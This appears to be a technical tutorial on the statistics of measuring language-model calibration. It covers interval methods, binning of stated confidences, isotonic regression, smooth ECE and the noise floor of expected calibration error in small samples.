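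The Wilson interval is a sensible default for most reliability diagrams. It has a simple formula, stays between 0% and 100%, and is about as wide on average as the Wald interval. At high stated confidence, however, it too often makes a calibrated model look overconfident, and overconfidence is usually what the evaluator is looking for. If a model gets eight out of ten questions right at a stated confidence of 95%, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, which indicates overconfidence because the upper limit is below 95%. A perfectly calibrated model would do that badly or worse 8.6% of the time, whereas a 95% interval should produce false alarms on that side about 2.5% of the time. At a stated confidence of 99%, one wrong answer in ten indicates overconfidence, because the Wilson upper limit is then 98.2%. A calibrated model makes at least one mistake in ten 9.6% of the time. In both examples,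 all the false alarms are false findings of overconfidence.

Brown and colleagues correct the Wilson interval for small samples with only one or two wrong answers. They replace the upper limit for accuracy with one based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. For one wrong answer in ten, the limit rises from 98.2% to 99.5%. For two, it rises from 94.3% to 96.5%, so the interval then includes the stated confidence of 95%. Checking the result against the Clopper-Pearson interval serves the same purpose. If a claim of overconfidence in a sparse high-confidence bin holds under Wilson but not under Clopper-Pearson, the evidence for it is weak.

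The choice of interval matters less as the number of questions in the bin grows. Anglin gives an example in which a classifier correctly identifies 88% of the relevant texts. With 30 texts, the Wald interval runs from 76% to nearly 100% and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%. With 300, the limits of the two intervals differ by half a percentage point. The Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals are already close to one another at around 40 answers.

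Bowyer and colleagues do not give a sample size above which the Wald interval is safe, because the threshold depends too much on the situation. Evaluators have little need for one, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and performs no worse in large samples.

### Questions needed in one bin

Better formulas make the intervals honest, but they can't make them narrow. For an interval of ±h around accuracy a, the number of answers needed in the bin is roughly

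n = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/h²

To detect a difference of h between accuracy and confidence with 80% power, the 1.96 becomes 2.8, as it did for the calibration gap.

| Accuracy in the bin | For ±10 points | For ±5 points | To detect a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 140 | 280 |
| 70% | 80 | 320 | 660 |
| 50% | 95 | 385 | 785 |

The Wilson interval requires almost the same numbers of answers as the formula in the ±5 column, but the approximation is worse at higher accuracies. At 95% accuracy, the formula gives 73 answers for ±5 points, while the Wilson interval requires 83 and its limits are no longer equally far from the observed accuracy.

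An evaluator cannot choose in advance which questions a model will answer with 90% confidence. If one answer in ten falls into the 90% bin, getting 140 answers in that bin takes about 1,400 questions. The evaluator can partly control how many answers a bin holds by choosing its boundaries, since wider bins hold more answers.

The formulas also assume independent answers, so they give intervals that are too narrow when a bin includes repeated runs of the same questions. For example, if a bin contains 30 answers from three runs of ten questions, and 27 are correct, the ordinary Wilson interval is 74% to 97%. With a design effect of 2.5, as in the earlier example of repeated runs, the 30 answers provide as much information as 12 independent ones, and the interval with n = 12 is about 63% to 98%.

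Anglin finds that intervals for grouped data need an adjusted sample size and, to allow for the small number of groups, a multiplier larger than 1.96. In simulations with questions in groups of five, Bowyer and colleagues found that Wald intervals had too little coverage in small samples, even with standard errors adjusted for the grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

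### Confidences that differ within a bin

So far, every answer in the bin has had a stated confidence of exactly 95%, but a real bin might cover everything from 90% to 100%. Suppose it holds five answers at 90%, three at 95% and two at 99%. Their mean confidence is 93.3%, so a perfectly calibrated model would get 93.3% of such answers right on average. The evaluator should compare the interval for accuracy with 93.3%. Comparing it with 95%, the middle of the bin, would make the model look 1.7 points more overconfident than it is.

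With ten answers, an error of 1.7 points hardly matters, but the error doesn't shrink as the bin fills up, and it can be larger. Models often give round numbers, and if every answer in the bin has a stated confidence of 0.90, using the bin's midpoint of 0.95 adds 5 points of false overconfidence. In a bin with 1,000 answers, the interval would be narrow enough for those 5 points to look like a real finding.

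Mean confidence is also an estimate, because another sample of questions would have a different mix of confidences. In a bin 0.1 wide, this adds little uncertainty. The standard deviation of the confidences is at most about 0.05, so with ten answers the standard error of their mean is at most about 1.6 points, compared with 9.5 points for the standard error of an accuracy of 90%. In very wide bins, it is better to compute an interval for the difference between confidence and outcome, as for the gap over the whole set.

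### Reading ten bins together

A reliability diagram typically has about ten bins, and readers look for the ones that stray from the diagonal. If each bin's 95% interval has exactly the right coverage, there is a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance that all ten contain their bin's true accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore appear miscalibrated in at least one bin in about 40% of such diagrams. An evaluator who reports the ordinary interval for the worst bin is quite likely to be reporting noise.

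Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, in at least 95% of studies, every interval contains its bin's true accuracy. The simplest way to build them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the bins. With ten bins, each interval must have 99.5% coverage, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval widens from 74–97% to 66–98%. For nine out of ten, it widens from 60–98% to 46–99%. Keeping ten simultaneous intervals at ±5 points takes about twice as many answers per bin as separate 95% intervals would, roughly 285 at 90% accuracy and 660 at 70%.

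The Wald interval is even less suitable with a Bonferroni correction, because its coverage falls further short at high confidence levels. Brown and colleagues calculated that a 99% Wald interval has an average coverage of 88.3% with 20 answers, and that with 45 answers or fewer its coverage never reaches 99% at any true accuracy. The Bonferroni guarantee holds only if every interval achieves its stated coverage, so this is one of the few cases where it is useful that the Clopper-Pearson interval is conservative. For nine correct answers out of ten, the 99.5% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 42% to just under 100%.

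An evaluator who decides before seeing the results to examine only one bin, such as the highest-confidence answers, can use an ordinary 95% interval for it, because the correction accounts for choosing among bins after seeing the results.

### Bars around the diagonal

All the intervals so far are drawn around the observed accuracy. Weather forecasters have another way to show the uncertainty. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced consistency bars, which show where the points would probably fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The bars come from simulation and work with any choice of bins. A simple version goes like this:

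1. Keep the model's confidences and discard the real outcomes.
2. For each answer, draw an imaginary outcome that is correct with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and for each bin draw a bar from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated accuracies.

The evaluator then adds the real points to the diagram. A point outside its bar is one that a calibrated model would rarely produce.

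For ten answers at 95% confidence, the simulated model gets ten right 60% of the time, nine right 32% of the time and eight right 7% of the time. The bar runs from 80% to 100%, so the observed nine out of ten is inside it, and only seven or fewer correct answers would fall outside. For ten answers at 70% confidence, the bar runs from 40% to 100%, so even ten correct answers would not show underconfidence.

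If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the Clopper-Pearson interval around the observed accuracy contains that confidence exactly when the observed accuracy lies inside the consistency bar. Consistency bars also account for differing confidences within a bin, because the simulation uses each answer's own confidence. They require only the model's confidences, so an evaluator can compute them before grading any answers and see which bins are too sparse to be useful.

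A consistency bar does not give a range for the model's true accuracy, so when a point falls outside its bar, the evaluator still needs an interval around the observed accuracy to judge how large the miscalibration might be. Ten consistency bars at the 95% level also produce false alarms as often as ten separate intervals do, so they need the same correction.

### Why crossing the diagonal is weak evidence of calibration

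When a bin holds few questions, an interval that crosses the diagonal, or a point inside its consistency bar, can be compatible with large miscalibration, though readers often take either as a sign that the model is well calibrated at that confidence. If a model answers nine out of ten questions correctly at a stated confidence of 95%, the Wilson interval for its accuracy includes 95%, but it also includes 65%, which would make the model 30 points overconfident.

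Even a serious error will usually go undetected in a bin with few answers. Suppose a model states 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. With ten answers, its accuracy falls below the consistency bar only if it gets seven or fewer right, which happens 32% of the time. In the other 68% of studies, the diagram would show no problem in that bin, despite an error of 15 points. Applying the correction for ten bins would make a miss even more likely.

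Checking bins one at a time can also hide a pattern they share. If ten bins of 30 answers each show 8 points of overconfidence, most of their intervals will cross the diagonal, because they extend 10 to 18 points on either side. But the gap over all 300 answers is also 8 points, with an interval of about ±5, so the model is clearly overconfident. Formal calibration tests can also combine evidence from several bins, although a nonsignificant result in a small study is no better evidence of calibration than an interval that crosses the diagonal.

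To support a claim of good calibration, the evaluator has to set the largest acceptable error in advance and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that tolerance. If the stated confidence is 90% and the tolerance is 5 points, the interval must lie between 85% and 95%. With 140 answers, the interval is about 10 points wide, so it fits only if the observed accuracy is almost exactly 90%. For a perfectly calibrated model to pass 80% of the time, the bin needs about 380 answers.

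## Grouping confidence scores when questions are few

Reliability diagrams and ECE both depend on how an evaluator groups the answers. Standard methods work best when confidences are spread over a continuous range, but a language model that states its confidence as a number tends to repeat a few round values.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to follow each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty). The questions were 1,000 from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were correct.

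Models still gave mostly multiples of five on unusual scales. When Dai and Wang asked for a number between 0 and 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of each model's replies.

When so many answers share so few confidence values, a small change in the bins can move a large part of the data from one bin to another. Dai and Wang computed ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU with different numbers of equal-width bins, using the same answers and confidences each time. They report that ECE changes by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but in their table it rises from 0.082 to 0.102, which is 24%.

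### Four ways to group 200 answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and states one of eight confidence values with each answer. The simplest grouping gives each value its own bin.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 4 | 67% | −7 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 5 | 63% | +8 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 9 | 75% | +5 |
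| 0.85 | 10 | 8 | 80% | +5 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 46 | 92% | −2 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 71 | 89% | +6 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 24 | 80% | +20 |

Mean confidence is 90% and accuracy is 84.5%, so the calibration gap is just under 6 points. The next table shows the results of grouping the same answers in other ways.

| Grouping | Answers in each occupied bin | Overconfidence in the top bin (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
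| One bin per value | 4, 6, 8, 12, 10, 50, 80, 30 | 20 | 0.071 |
| Ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the top bin | 4, 6, 8, 22, 160 | 6 | 0.061 |
| Ten equal-width bins, 0.90 in the bin below | 4, 6, 8, 12, 60, 110 | 10 | 0.066 |
| Ten equal-count bins | 20 in each | 0 to 30, depending on file order | 0.057 to 0.137 |
| Three wide bins | 40, 130, 30 | 20 | 0.057 |

Giving each stated confidence its own bin preserves the exact values but exaggerates the scatter at the low end. The model looks 7 points underconfident at 0.60 and 8 points overconfident at 0.70, but one different answer in either bin would change that bin's figure by more than 12 points.

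Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts. Five of the ten bins are empty here, and one holds 160 of the 200 answers. Overconfidence in that bin averages 6 points, which hides the 20-point error on the answers given with full confidence.

The result also depends on which bin includes a confidence that falls exactly on an edge, such as 0.90, and few evaluators report this. The definition in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) puts 0.90 in the upper bin, while Guo and colleagues' definition puts it in the lower one. That choice moves 50 answers, a quarter of the data, and changes the overconfidence in the top bin from 6 to 10 points. Switching from 10 to 11 bins has the same effect. Evaluators can easily avoid this problem by placing the edges between the values that models use, for example at 0.875 or 0.925.

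The three wide bins in the table cover confidences of 0.85 or below, 0.90 or 0.95, and 1.00. Each now holds enough answers for a usable interval.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or less | 40 | 73% | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 0.90 or 0.95 | 130 | 93% | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| 1.00 | 30 | 100% | 80% | 63% to 90% |

Only the answers with a stated confidence of 1.00 are clearly miscalibrated. The wide bins hide the difference between 0.90, where the model was slightly underconfident, and 0.95, where it was 6 points overconfident. They also average over all confidence levels from 0.50 to 0.85, so a model that was badly overconfident at some of those levels and badly underconfident at others could appear well calibrated.

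### Why ties defeat equal-count bins

Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass or quantile bins, are a common way to avoid empty bins. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size. Lane cites work showing that ECE is less biased with these bins than with equal-width ones. Equal-count bins suit token probabilities, which rarely repeat exactly.

Some answers have the same stated confidence. In the example, the third and fourth bins, with 20 answers each, contain only answers at 0.90. The confidences don't determine which of these answers go in which bin, so the software usually assigns them in file order. If all four wrong answers at 0.90 land in the third bin, that bin shows an accuracy of 80% and the fourth shows 100%, even though the stated confidence is the same in both.

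ECE for these 200 answers ranges from 0.057 to 0.137 depending on how tied answers are ordered, and averages about 0.075 when the order is random. But real files are seldom in random order. If the questions are sorted by category, the bins partly separate the categories, and a difference in difficulty between history and chemistry can look like a calibration error.

Some software avoids splitting ties by computing bin edges from percentiles and dropping duplicate edges. In the example, a typical version of this method returns five bins instead of the ten requested, and they hold 30, 10, 50, 80 and 30 answers. This grouping is reasonable, but the counts are unequal, so describing it as "ten equal-count bins" in the methods section would mislead readers.

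Dai and Wang found that ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins. They don't describe a rule for ties, so it's hard to know how much smaller this difference would have been if the file had been ordered differently. In the examples Dai and Wang report where models used a scale from 0 to 20, the two kinds of bin gave ECE values within 0.01 of each other.

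### How many bins

Using more bins reduces the averaging of different errors within each bin, but leaves fewer answers per bin, so each bin's measured accuracy is noisier. It also tends to raise the expected calibration error (ECE), even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

To see how the two effects trade off, suppose a model gives 200 answers with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.0, and is right 80% of the time whatever its confidence. Its true error runs from 30 points of underconfidence at 0.5 to 20 points of overconfidence at 1.0. An evaluator uses the error measured in each bin as the estimate for every answer in that bin. The table shows how far off that estimate typically is.

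| Bins | From averaging within the bin (points) | From chance (points) | Combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

The best number of bins is four in this case and six with 1,000 answers. A model whose error varied less with confidence would need even fewer bins to capture that variation.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) derives how the best number of equal-count bins grows with the number of answers when confidences are continuous. With m bins and n answers, the variance grows in proportion to m/n and the squared error from averaging within bins shrinks in proportion to 1/m². The best m therefore grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so doubling the number of bins takes eight times as many answers. The theory gives only this rate of growth.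 The cube root of 200 is about 6, but the best number of bins for a particular study with 200 answers could be several times higher or lower.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used a different formula, Sturges' rule, which sets the number of bins for n questions to log₂(n) + 1, rounded up. The paper measured how training a model to agree with users' wrong answers affected its calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions, for which the rule gives 11 equal-count bins. For 200 questions, it gives nine bins of about 22 answers each, and the interval around an accuracy of 85% in such a bin is roughly ±15 points.

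Herbert Sturges proposed the rule in 1926 for drawing histograms. It assumes that the data are roughly bell-shaped and is meant to show that shape clearly. It does not account for the accuracy of the answers in each bin, which is what a reliability diagram plots.

Sahoo reports that other rules gave the same conclusions with 500 questions or more, and that using 15 or 32 bins for his 1,000 questions did not change the ranking of his three models. But the three ECE values were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103, and the differences were not statistically significant, so a new sample of questions could reverse the ranking even if the choice of bins does not. He did not check sets as small as 200 questions, for which the calculation above suggests that nine bins are too many.

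Lane describes choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which fits the bins on part of the data and tests them on the rest. In one task with 5,000 answers, this method selected 14 bins. If the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, it would be about five for 200 answers.

The other method, a monotonic sweep, uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. For the 200 invented answers, that is eight equal-width bins. Nine would separate the answers given at 0.60 confidence from those at 0.70, and accuracy falls between them, from 4 of 6 right to 5 of 8. A difference that small is almost certainly noise, so with sparse data the method is almost as arbitrary as picking a number of bins.

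### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues got three very different reliability diagrams from the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, when they used 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. To avoid this sensitivity to the number of bins, they propose isotonic regression, which determines the groups from the data by assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

The method starts with one group for each confidence value and works upwards. Whenever a group's accuracy is lower than the previous group's, the method merges the two and computes their combined accuracy. It then checks the merged group against the one before it, and continues until accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

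In the example, accuracy falls from 67% at a confidence of 0.60 to 63% at 0.70, so these two groups merge, with a combined accuracy of 64%. The 0.90 and 0.95 groups merge at 90%. Accuracy at 1.00 is only 80%, so that group joins them, and the combined accuracy becomes 88%. The finished diagram has five levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 14 | 64% |
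| 0.80 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.85 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 160 | 88% |

The evaluator has made no choices about bins, and anyone with the same data will get the same diagram. However, the apparent overconfidence at 1.00 has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The method may have hidden a real drop in accuracy between answers given at 0.90 and those given at 1.00, or it may have only removed noise. The 12-point difference in accuracy between the two values has a 95% interval of about ±16 points, so it could be either. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that violations of the assumption that accuracy never falls as confidence rises appear as flat segments. A long flat stretch is therefore a warning sign, and a reader who sees one should look at the raw counts.

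Dimitriadis and colleagues use resampling to add uncertainty bands to the fitted curve. For a consistency band, they simulate outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model, and they adapt Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars by refitting the curve to each set of simulated outcomes. For a confidence band, they simulate outcomes from the fitted curve instead. In their simulations, 90% bands of both kinds generally had accurate or slightly conservative coverage.

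That coverage is an average over all the confidence values, so it could be worse at an end of the range with few forecasts. In the same simulations, isotonic regression estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning method tested, at every sample size. However, the simulated forecasts were all perfectly calibrated, which guaranteed isotonic regression's assumption that accuracy rises with confidence.

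Isotonic regression is least reliable at the two ends of the confidence range. If every answer has a different confidence and the most confident one is correct, the fitted accuracy at the top is 100%, because there is no wrong answer with higher confidence to lower the average. For a model that is right 80% of the time at high confidence, this happens in 80% of studies. The problem is smaller with stated confidences because several answers usually share the top value. But at the low end of the example, the fitted accuracy of 50% comes from four answers, and its Wilson interval runs from 15% to 85%.

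### Kernel smoothing

Another alternative replaces bins with a moving average. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, object that ordinary ECE can jump when a confidence moves slightly across a bin edge. Their method works as follows:

1. For every point on the confidence scale, average the outcomes of all the answers, giving more weight to those with nearby confidences. The weights follow a bell curve, with an adjustment at 0 and 1 where the scale ends.
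2. Plot these averages as a continuous curve in place of the separate points of a reliability diagram.
3. Average the absolute difference between the smoothed outcomes and the smoothed confidences, giving more weight to parts of the scale that hold more answers. This is the smooth ECE.
4. Set the width of the bell curve, called the bandwidth, so that it equals the smooth ECE itself.

The last step removes the need to choose a number of bins. A badly calibrated model gets a wide bandwidth, because a large error is visible without fine detail, while a well-calibrated one gets a narrow bandwidth.

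For the 200 answers, the bandwidth and the score are both about 0.06. The bandwidth is wider than the step from 0.95 to 1.00, so the 80 answers at 0.95 count heavily towards the estimate at 1.00. The curve shows an accuracy of about 86% at 1.00, while the model's actual accuracy there was 80%.

Kernel smoothing assumes that answers with similar confidences have similar accuracy. This is plausible for token probabilities but more doubtful for a model that gives 100 by default, as Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to do. Such a model's answers at 100 may be very different from its answers at 95.

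Where answers are sparse, the smooth curve depends on the nearest ones. The example has no answers between 0.70 and 0.80, but the curve still crosses that range. Błasiok and Nakkiran vary the thickness of the line to show how many answers lie near each point, and they add intervals from bootstrap resampling. Both features are important in a small study, because without them the smooth line looks far more certain than a scatter plot of the same ten points.

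### What to fix before grading

Grouping the same 200 answers in different ways gives 6, 10 or 20 points of overconfidence at the top of the scale. An evaluator who chooses the bins after seeing the results can pick any of these figures without appearing to do anything improper. Looking at the confidences alone is safe, because they don't reveal which answers are correct. A workable procedure is to collect the confidences, settle the following points in writing, and only then grade the answers.

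1. Record the confidence scale and the exact wording of the request. Dai and Wang found that all six models had a lower ECE on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, so results from different scales are not comparable.
2. Count the answers at each distinct value. If a few values cover most of the answers, group by value. If nearly every confidence is different, use four or five equal-count bins for 200 answers.
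3. Set a minimum group size, such as 30, and merge smaller neighbouring values until they reach it. Thirty answers give an interval of about ±14 points at 80% accuracy, which is enough to plot a point but rarely enough to support a claim about it.
4. Keep answers at 1.00 in their own group even if there are fewer than 30, because a single wrong answer there already contradicts the stated confidence.
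5. Place every edge between two values that the model used, and never split answers with the same confidence.
6. Name the one group, if any, that the study will make a claim about, and the interval method it will use.
7. Choose one alternative, such as isotonic regression, and commit to publishing its result next to the main one.

For the invented data, these rules produce four groups of 40, 50, 80 and 30 answers, covering confidences up to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The evaluator should also publish the counts for all eight original values, which take up only eight lines and let readers try any other grouping.

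## Why expected calibration error comes out too high in small samples

With one bin per stated confidence, the 200 invented answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model that gave the same confidences would have an ECE of about 0.040 on average, from chance alone. Evaluators call this average the noise floor, or null ECE, and a small study's ECE is hard to interpret without it.

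In a small sample, even a calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) above zero, because ECE averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy in each bin. By chance, the model gets too many answers right in some bins and too few in others. These differences tend to cancel in the calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy), but ECE counts them all as error.

### How much chance adds

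Suppose a calibrated model gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 16 right on average, but exactly 16 only 22% of the time. If it gets 14 or 18 right, the bin's measured error is 10 percentage points.

The accuracy in a bin of n_b answers has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n_b), where p is the confidence. A normally distributed error centred on zero has an average absolute size of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The average error in a calibrated model's bin is therefore roughly

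√(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)/n_b)

For 20 answers at 0.8, this is about 7 points. With B equal-count bins, each bin holds n/B answers, so for the whole set

noise floor ≈ 0.80 × average of √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n)

If the confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the average of √(p(1 − p)) is 0.39, and the floor is about 0.31 × √(B/n). With ten bins, the floor is 0.070 for 200 questions, 0.044 for 500 and 0.022 for 2,000. Halving it takes four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins.

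The noise floor also depends on the model's confidences. A bin of answers at 0.55 has more than twice the chance error of an equally large bin at 0.95. Two models that answer the same questions can therefore have different noise floors, which complicates any comparison of their ECEs.

Chance raises ECE most for models that are nearly calibrated. The next table shows this for a single bin whose accuracy has a standard error of 8 points, which is typical for about 20 answers at 85% accuracy.

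| True error in the bin (points) | Average measured error (points) | Added by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

When the true error is 20 points, chance raises the measured error about as often as it lowers it, so the average is right. But when the true error is zero, chance can only raise the measured error, so the average is too high.

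An evaluator shouldn't simply subtract the noise floor from ECE, because the result can be far too low. In the table, a true error of 5 points gives an average ECE of 7.6 points, and subtracting the noise floor of 6.4 leaves only 1.2. Because true errors of 0 and 5 points produce almost the same average ECE, an evaluator can hardly use ECE in a small study to distinguish a calibrated model from a moderately miscalibrated one.

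### Averaging within bins lowers ECE

Wide bins push ECE down instead, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binned calibration error cannot exceed the true calibration error. They also show that, for any choice of bins, a model can have a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

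Such extreme cases occur only when errors change sign inside every bin. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, averaging within a bin doesn't cancel any errors, so even a single bin gives the right ECE on average.

The table shows how both biases affect the average measured ECE of two models, each giving 200 answers with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The first model is perfectly calibrated. The second is right 80% of the time whatever its confidence, as in the earlier example on choosing the number of bins, so its true ECE is 0.13. The averages are calculated using the normal approximation.

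| Equal-count bins | Calibrated model (true ECE 0) | Model that is always 80% accurate (true ECE 0.13) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

With a single bin, most of the second model's error is missed, because its underconfidence at low confidences cancels much of its overconfidence at high ones. Two or four bins are enough to separate the underconfidence from the overconfidence, and more bins mostly add noise.

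With much more data, averaging within bins can make the measured error too low. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but they found with finer bins that it was at least twice that. They used squared differences, so averaging hides some of the error even when it varies only in size within a bin, not in direction. In a study with a few hundred questions, by contrast, a high ECE is more likely to come from chance than a low one is to come from averaging.

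### Simulations where the true error is known

In a real study the true calibration error is unknown, so nobody can tell how far off ECE is. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) used simulation to solve this problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for how often the model gives each confidence level and one for its accuracy at that level. Together, the two curves determine the true error exactly. The researchers then drew artificial datasets from the curves, estimated the error in each, and compared the average estimate with the true error.

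To show the problem at its worst, researchers replaced one classifier's accuracy curve with a perfectly calibrated one and drew a million datasets of 200 answers each. Estimates from the usual method, with 15 equal-width bins, consistently showed substantial miscalibration.

The size of the bias depends on how the confidences are distributed, so no single correction works for every model. In another simulation with 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on that distribution. Roelofs and colleagues report root-mean-square errors throughout. They square the difference in each bin, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large errors more weight than ECE does.

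Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned method in the study. The classifiers gave mostly high confidences, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and scattered a few over the rest. The classifiers' confidences also rarely repeated. But a language model that states round numbers often repeats them, so equal-count bins have to split tied answers and may lose their advantage.

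They also tested whether the bias affects practical decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, they used the measured error to choose among three methods of recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidences to match its accuracy. With the usual ECE, they picked the best method for 3 of the 10 classifiers, about as many as they would have by guessing at random. With the monotonic sweep, the alternative they propose, they picked it for 7.

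This evidence is weaker than it looks. Both the sweep and the usual ECE were right in three cases, and only the sweep was right in four others, but a split of four to none has a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The true calibration errors of real classifiers are unknown, so the "best" method was determined from fitted accuracy curves. These curves all rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes, which may favor the sweep.

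Their results on detecting miscalibration are more useful for planning. They simulated models with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With the calibration gap, about 530 questions are enough to detect 5 points of average overconfidence, because it measures a single kind of error instead of any departure from the diagonal.

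### Measuring the noise floor

The formula above gives a quick estimate of the noise floor. Simulation using a study's actual confidences and bins is more accurate and takes only a few lines of code.

1. Simulate outcomes for a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences, as for consistency bars.
2. Compute ECE from the simulated outcomes, with exactly the same bins as in the real analysis.
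3. Repeat at least 200 times. The average is the noise floor.
4. Find the share of simulated ECEs that are at least as large as the real one. This share is a p-value for perfect calibration.

Two hundred repeats are enough to estimate the average simulated ECE. With 200 questions and ten bins, simulated ECEs have a standard deviation of about 0.017, so their average over 200 repeats is accurate to about 0.001. Estimating the p-value takes more repeats, because only ten of 200 simulated values lie in the top 5%, but a few thousand repeats run in seconds.

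For the invented answers, the results depend on the bins as follows.

| Grouping | Measured ECE | Noise floor | Top 5% of simulated ECEs start at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bin per stated confidence | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.06 |
| Three wide bins | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

With three bins, the measured ECE is lower but easier to distinguish from noise, because the noise floor falls by almost half. The model looks miscalibrated in both cases.

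In the simulation, every answer with a stated confidence of exactly 1.00 is correct, so these answers add nothing to the floor. In the example, six of the real answers at 1.00 are wrong, which is enough to rule out perfect calibration. But a model that rounds to whole percentages may state 100% when its confidence is 99.6%. An evaluator can allow for this by repeating the simulation with 0.995 in place of 1.00.

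The simulation also treats the answers as independent, so the simulated floor is too low when the data include related questions or repeated runs. With a design effect of 4, the true floor is about twice the simulated one.

### TypedBench

*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports every ECE next to its noise floor, using 15 equal-width bins and 200 redraws. Its benchmark tests models that return a probability for each of several fixed answers without writing any text. A typical task is to assign a priority from 0 to 4 to a customer's complaint.

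With 500 items per task, the noise floors ranged from 0.002, where models put nearly all their probability on one option, to 0.049, where they spread it over several. An ECE of 0.04 would be 20 times the lowest floor but below the highest. Sharma and colleagues therefore report the ratio of ECE to the floor and never compare raw ECEs across questions.

Under perfect calibration the ratio averages 1, and they say that chance can raise it to about 1.5. That is about right when many bins contribute equally. With ten equally noisy bins, 5% of calibrated models would have a ratio above 1.4. This threshold rises to 2.0 with two bins and 2.5 with one. Models that are nearly always confident put most of their answers in the top bin, so for them a ratio of 2 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

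For example, suppose a model answers 500 questions with an average confidence of 99.6%, all in one bin. If it is calibrated, it will make two mistakes on average, and its noise floor is about 0.0022. If it makes none, its ECE is 0.004, and the ratio of ECE to noise floor is about 1.85. A calibrated model would make no mistakes 13% of the time. One model in TypedBench has a ratio of 1.9 on a task where it got every answer right, which may be due to chance alone.

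The ratio doesn't measure how serious an error is, either. With a floor of 0.002, a ratio of 4 means an ECE of 0.008, which hardly matters in most uses, while a ratio of 1.5 with a floor of 0.049 means an ECE of 0.074. The ratio also grows with the number of questions, because the floor falls while a real error stays the same. It works best as a rough test of whether there is any miscalibration, reported alongside the ECE itself.

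The customer complaints in TypedBench come from only 15 templates. Sharma and colleagues account for this by resampling whole templates when they compute intervals for the cost of decisions, but their noise floors treat the 500 items as independent. Some of the ratios between 1.5 and 3 could therefore be closer to chance than they appear.

### Subtracting the chance error

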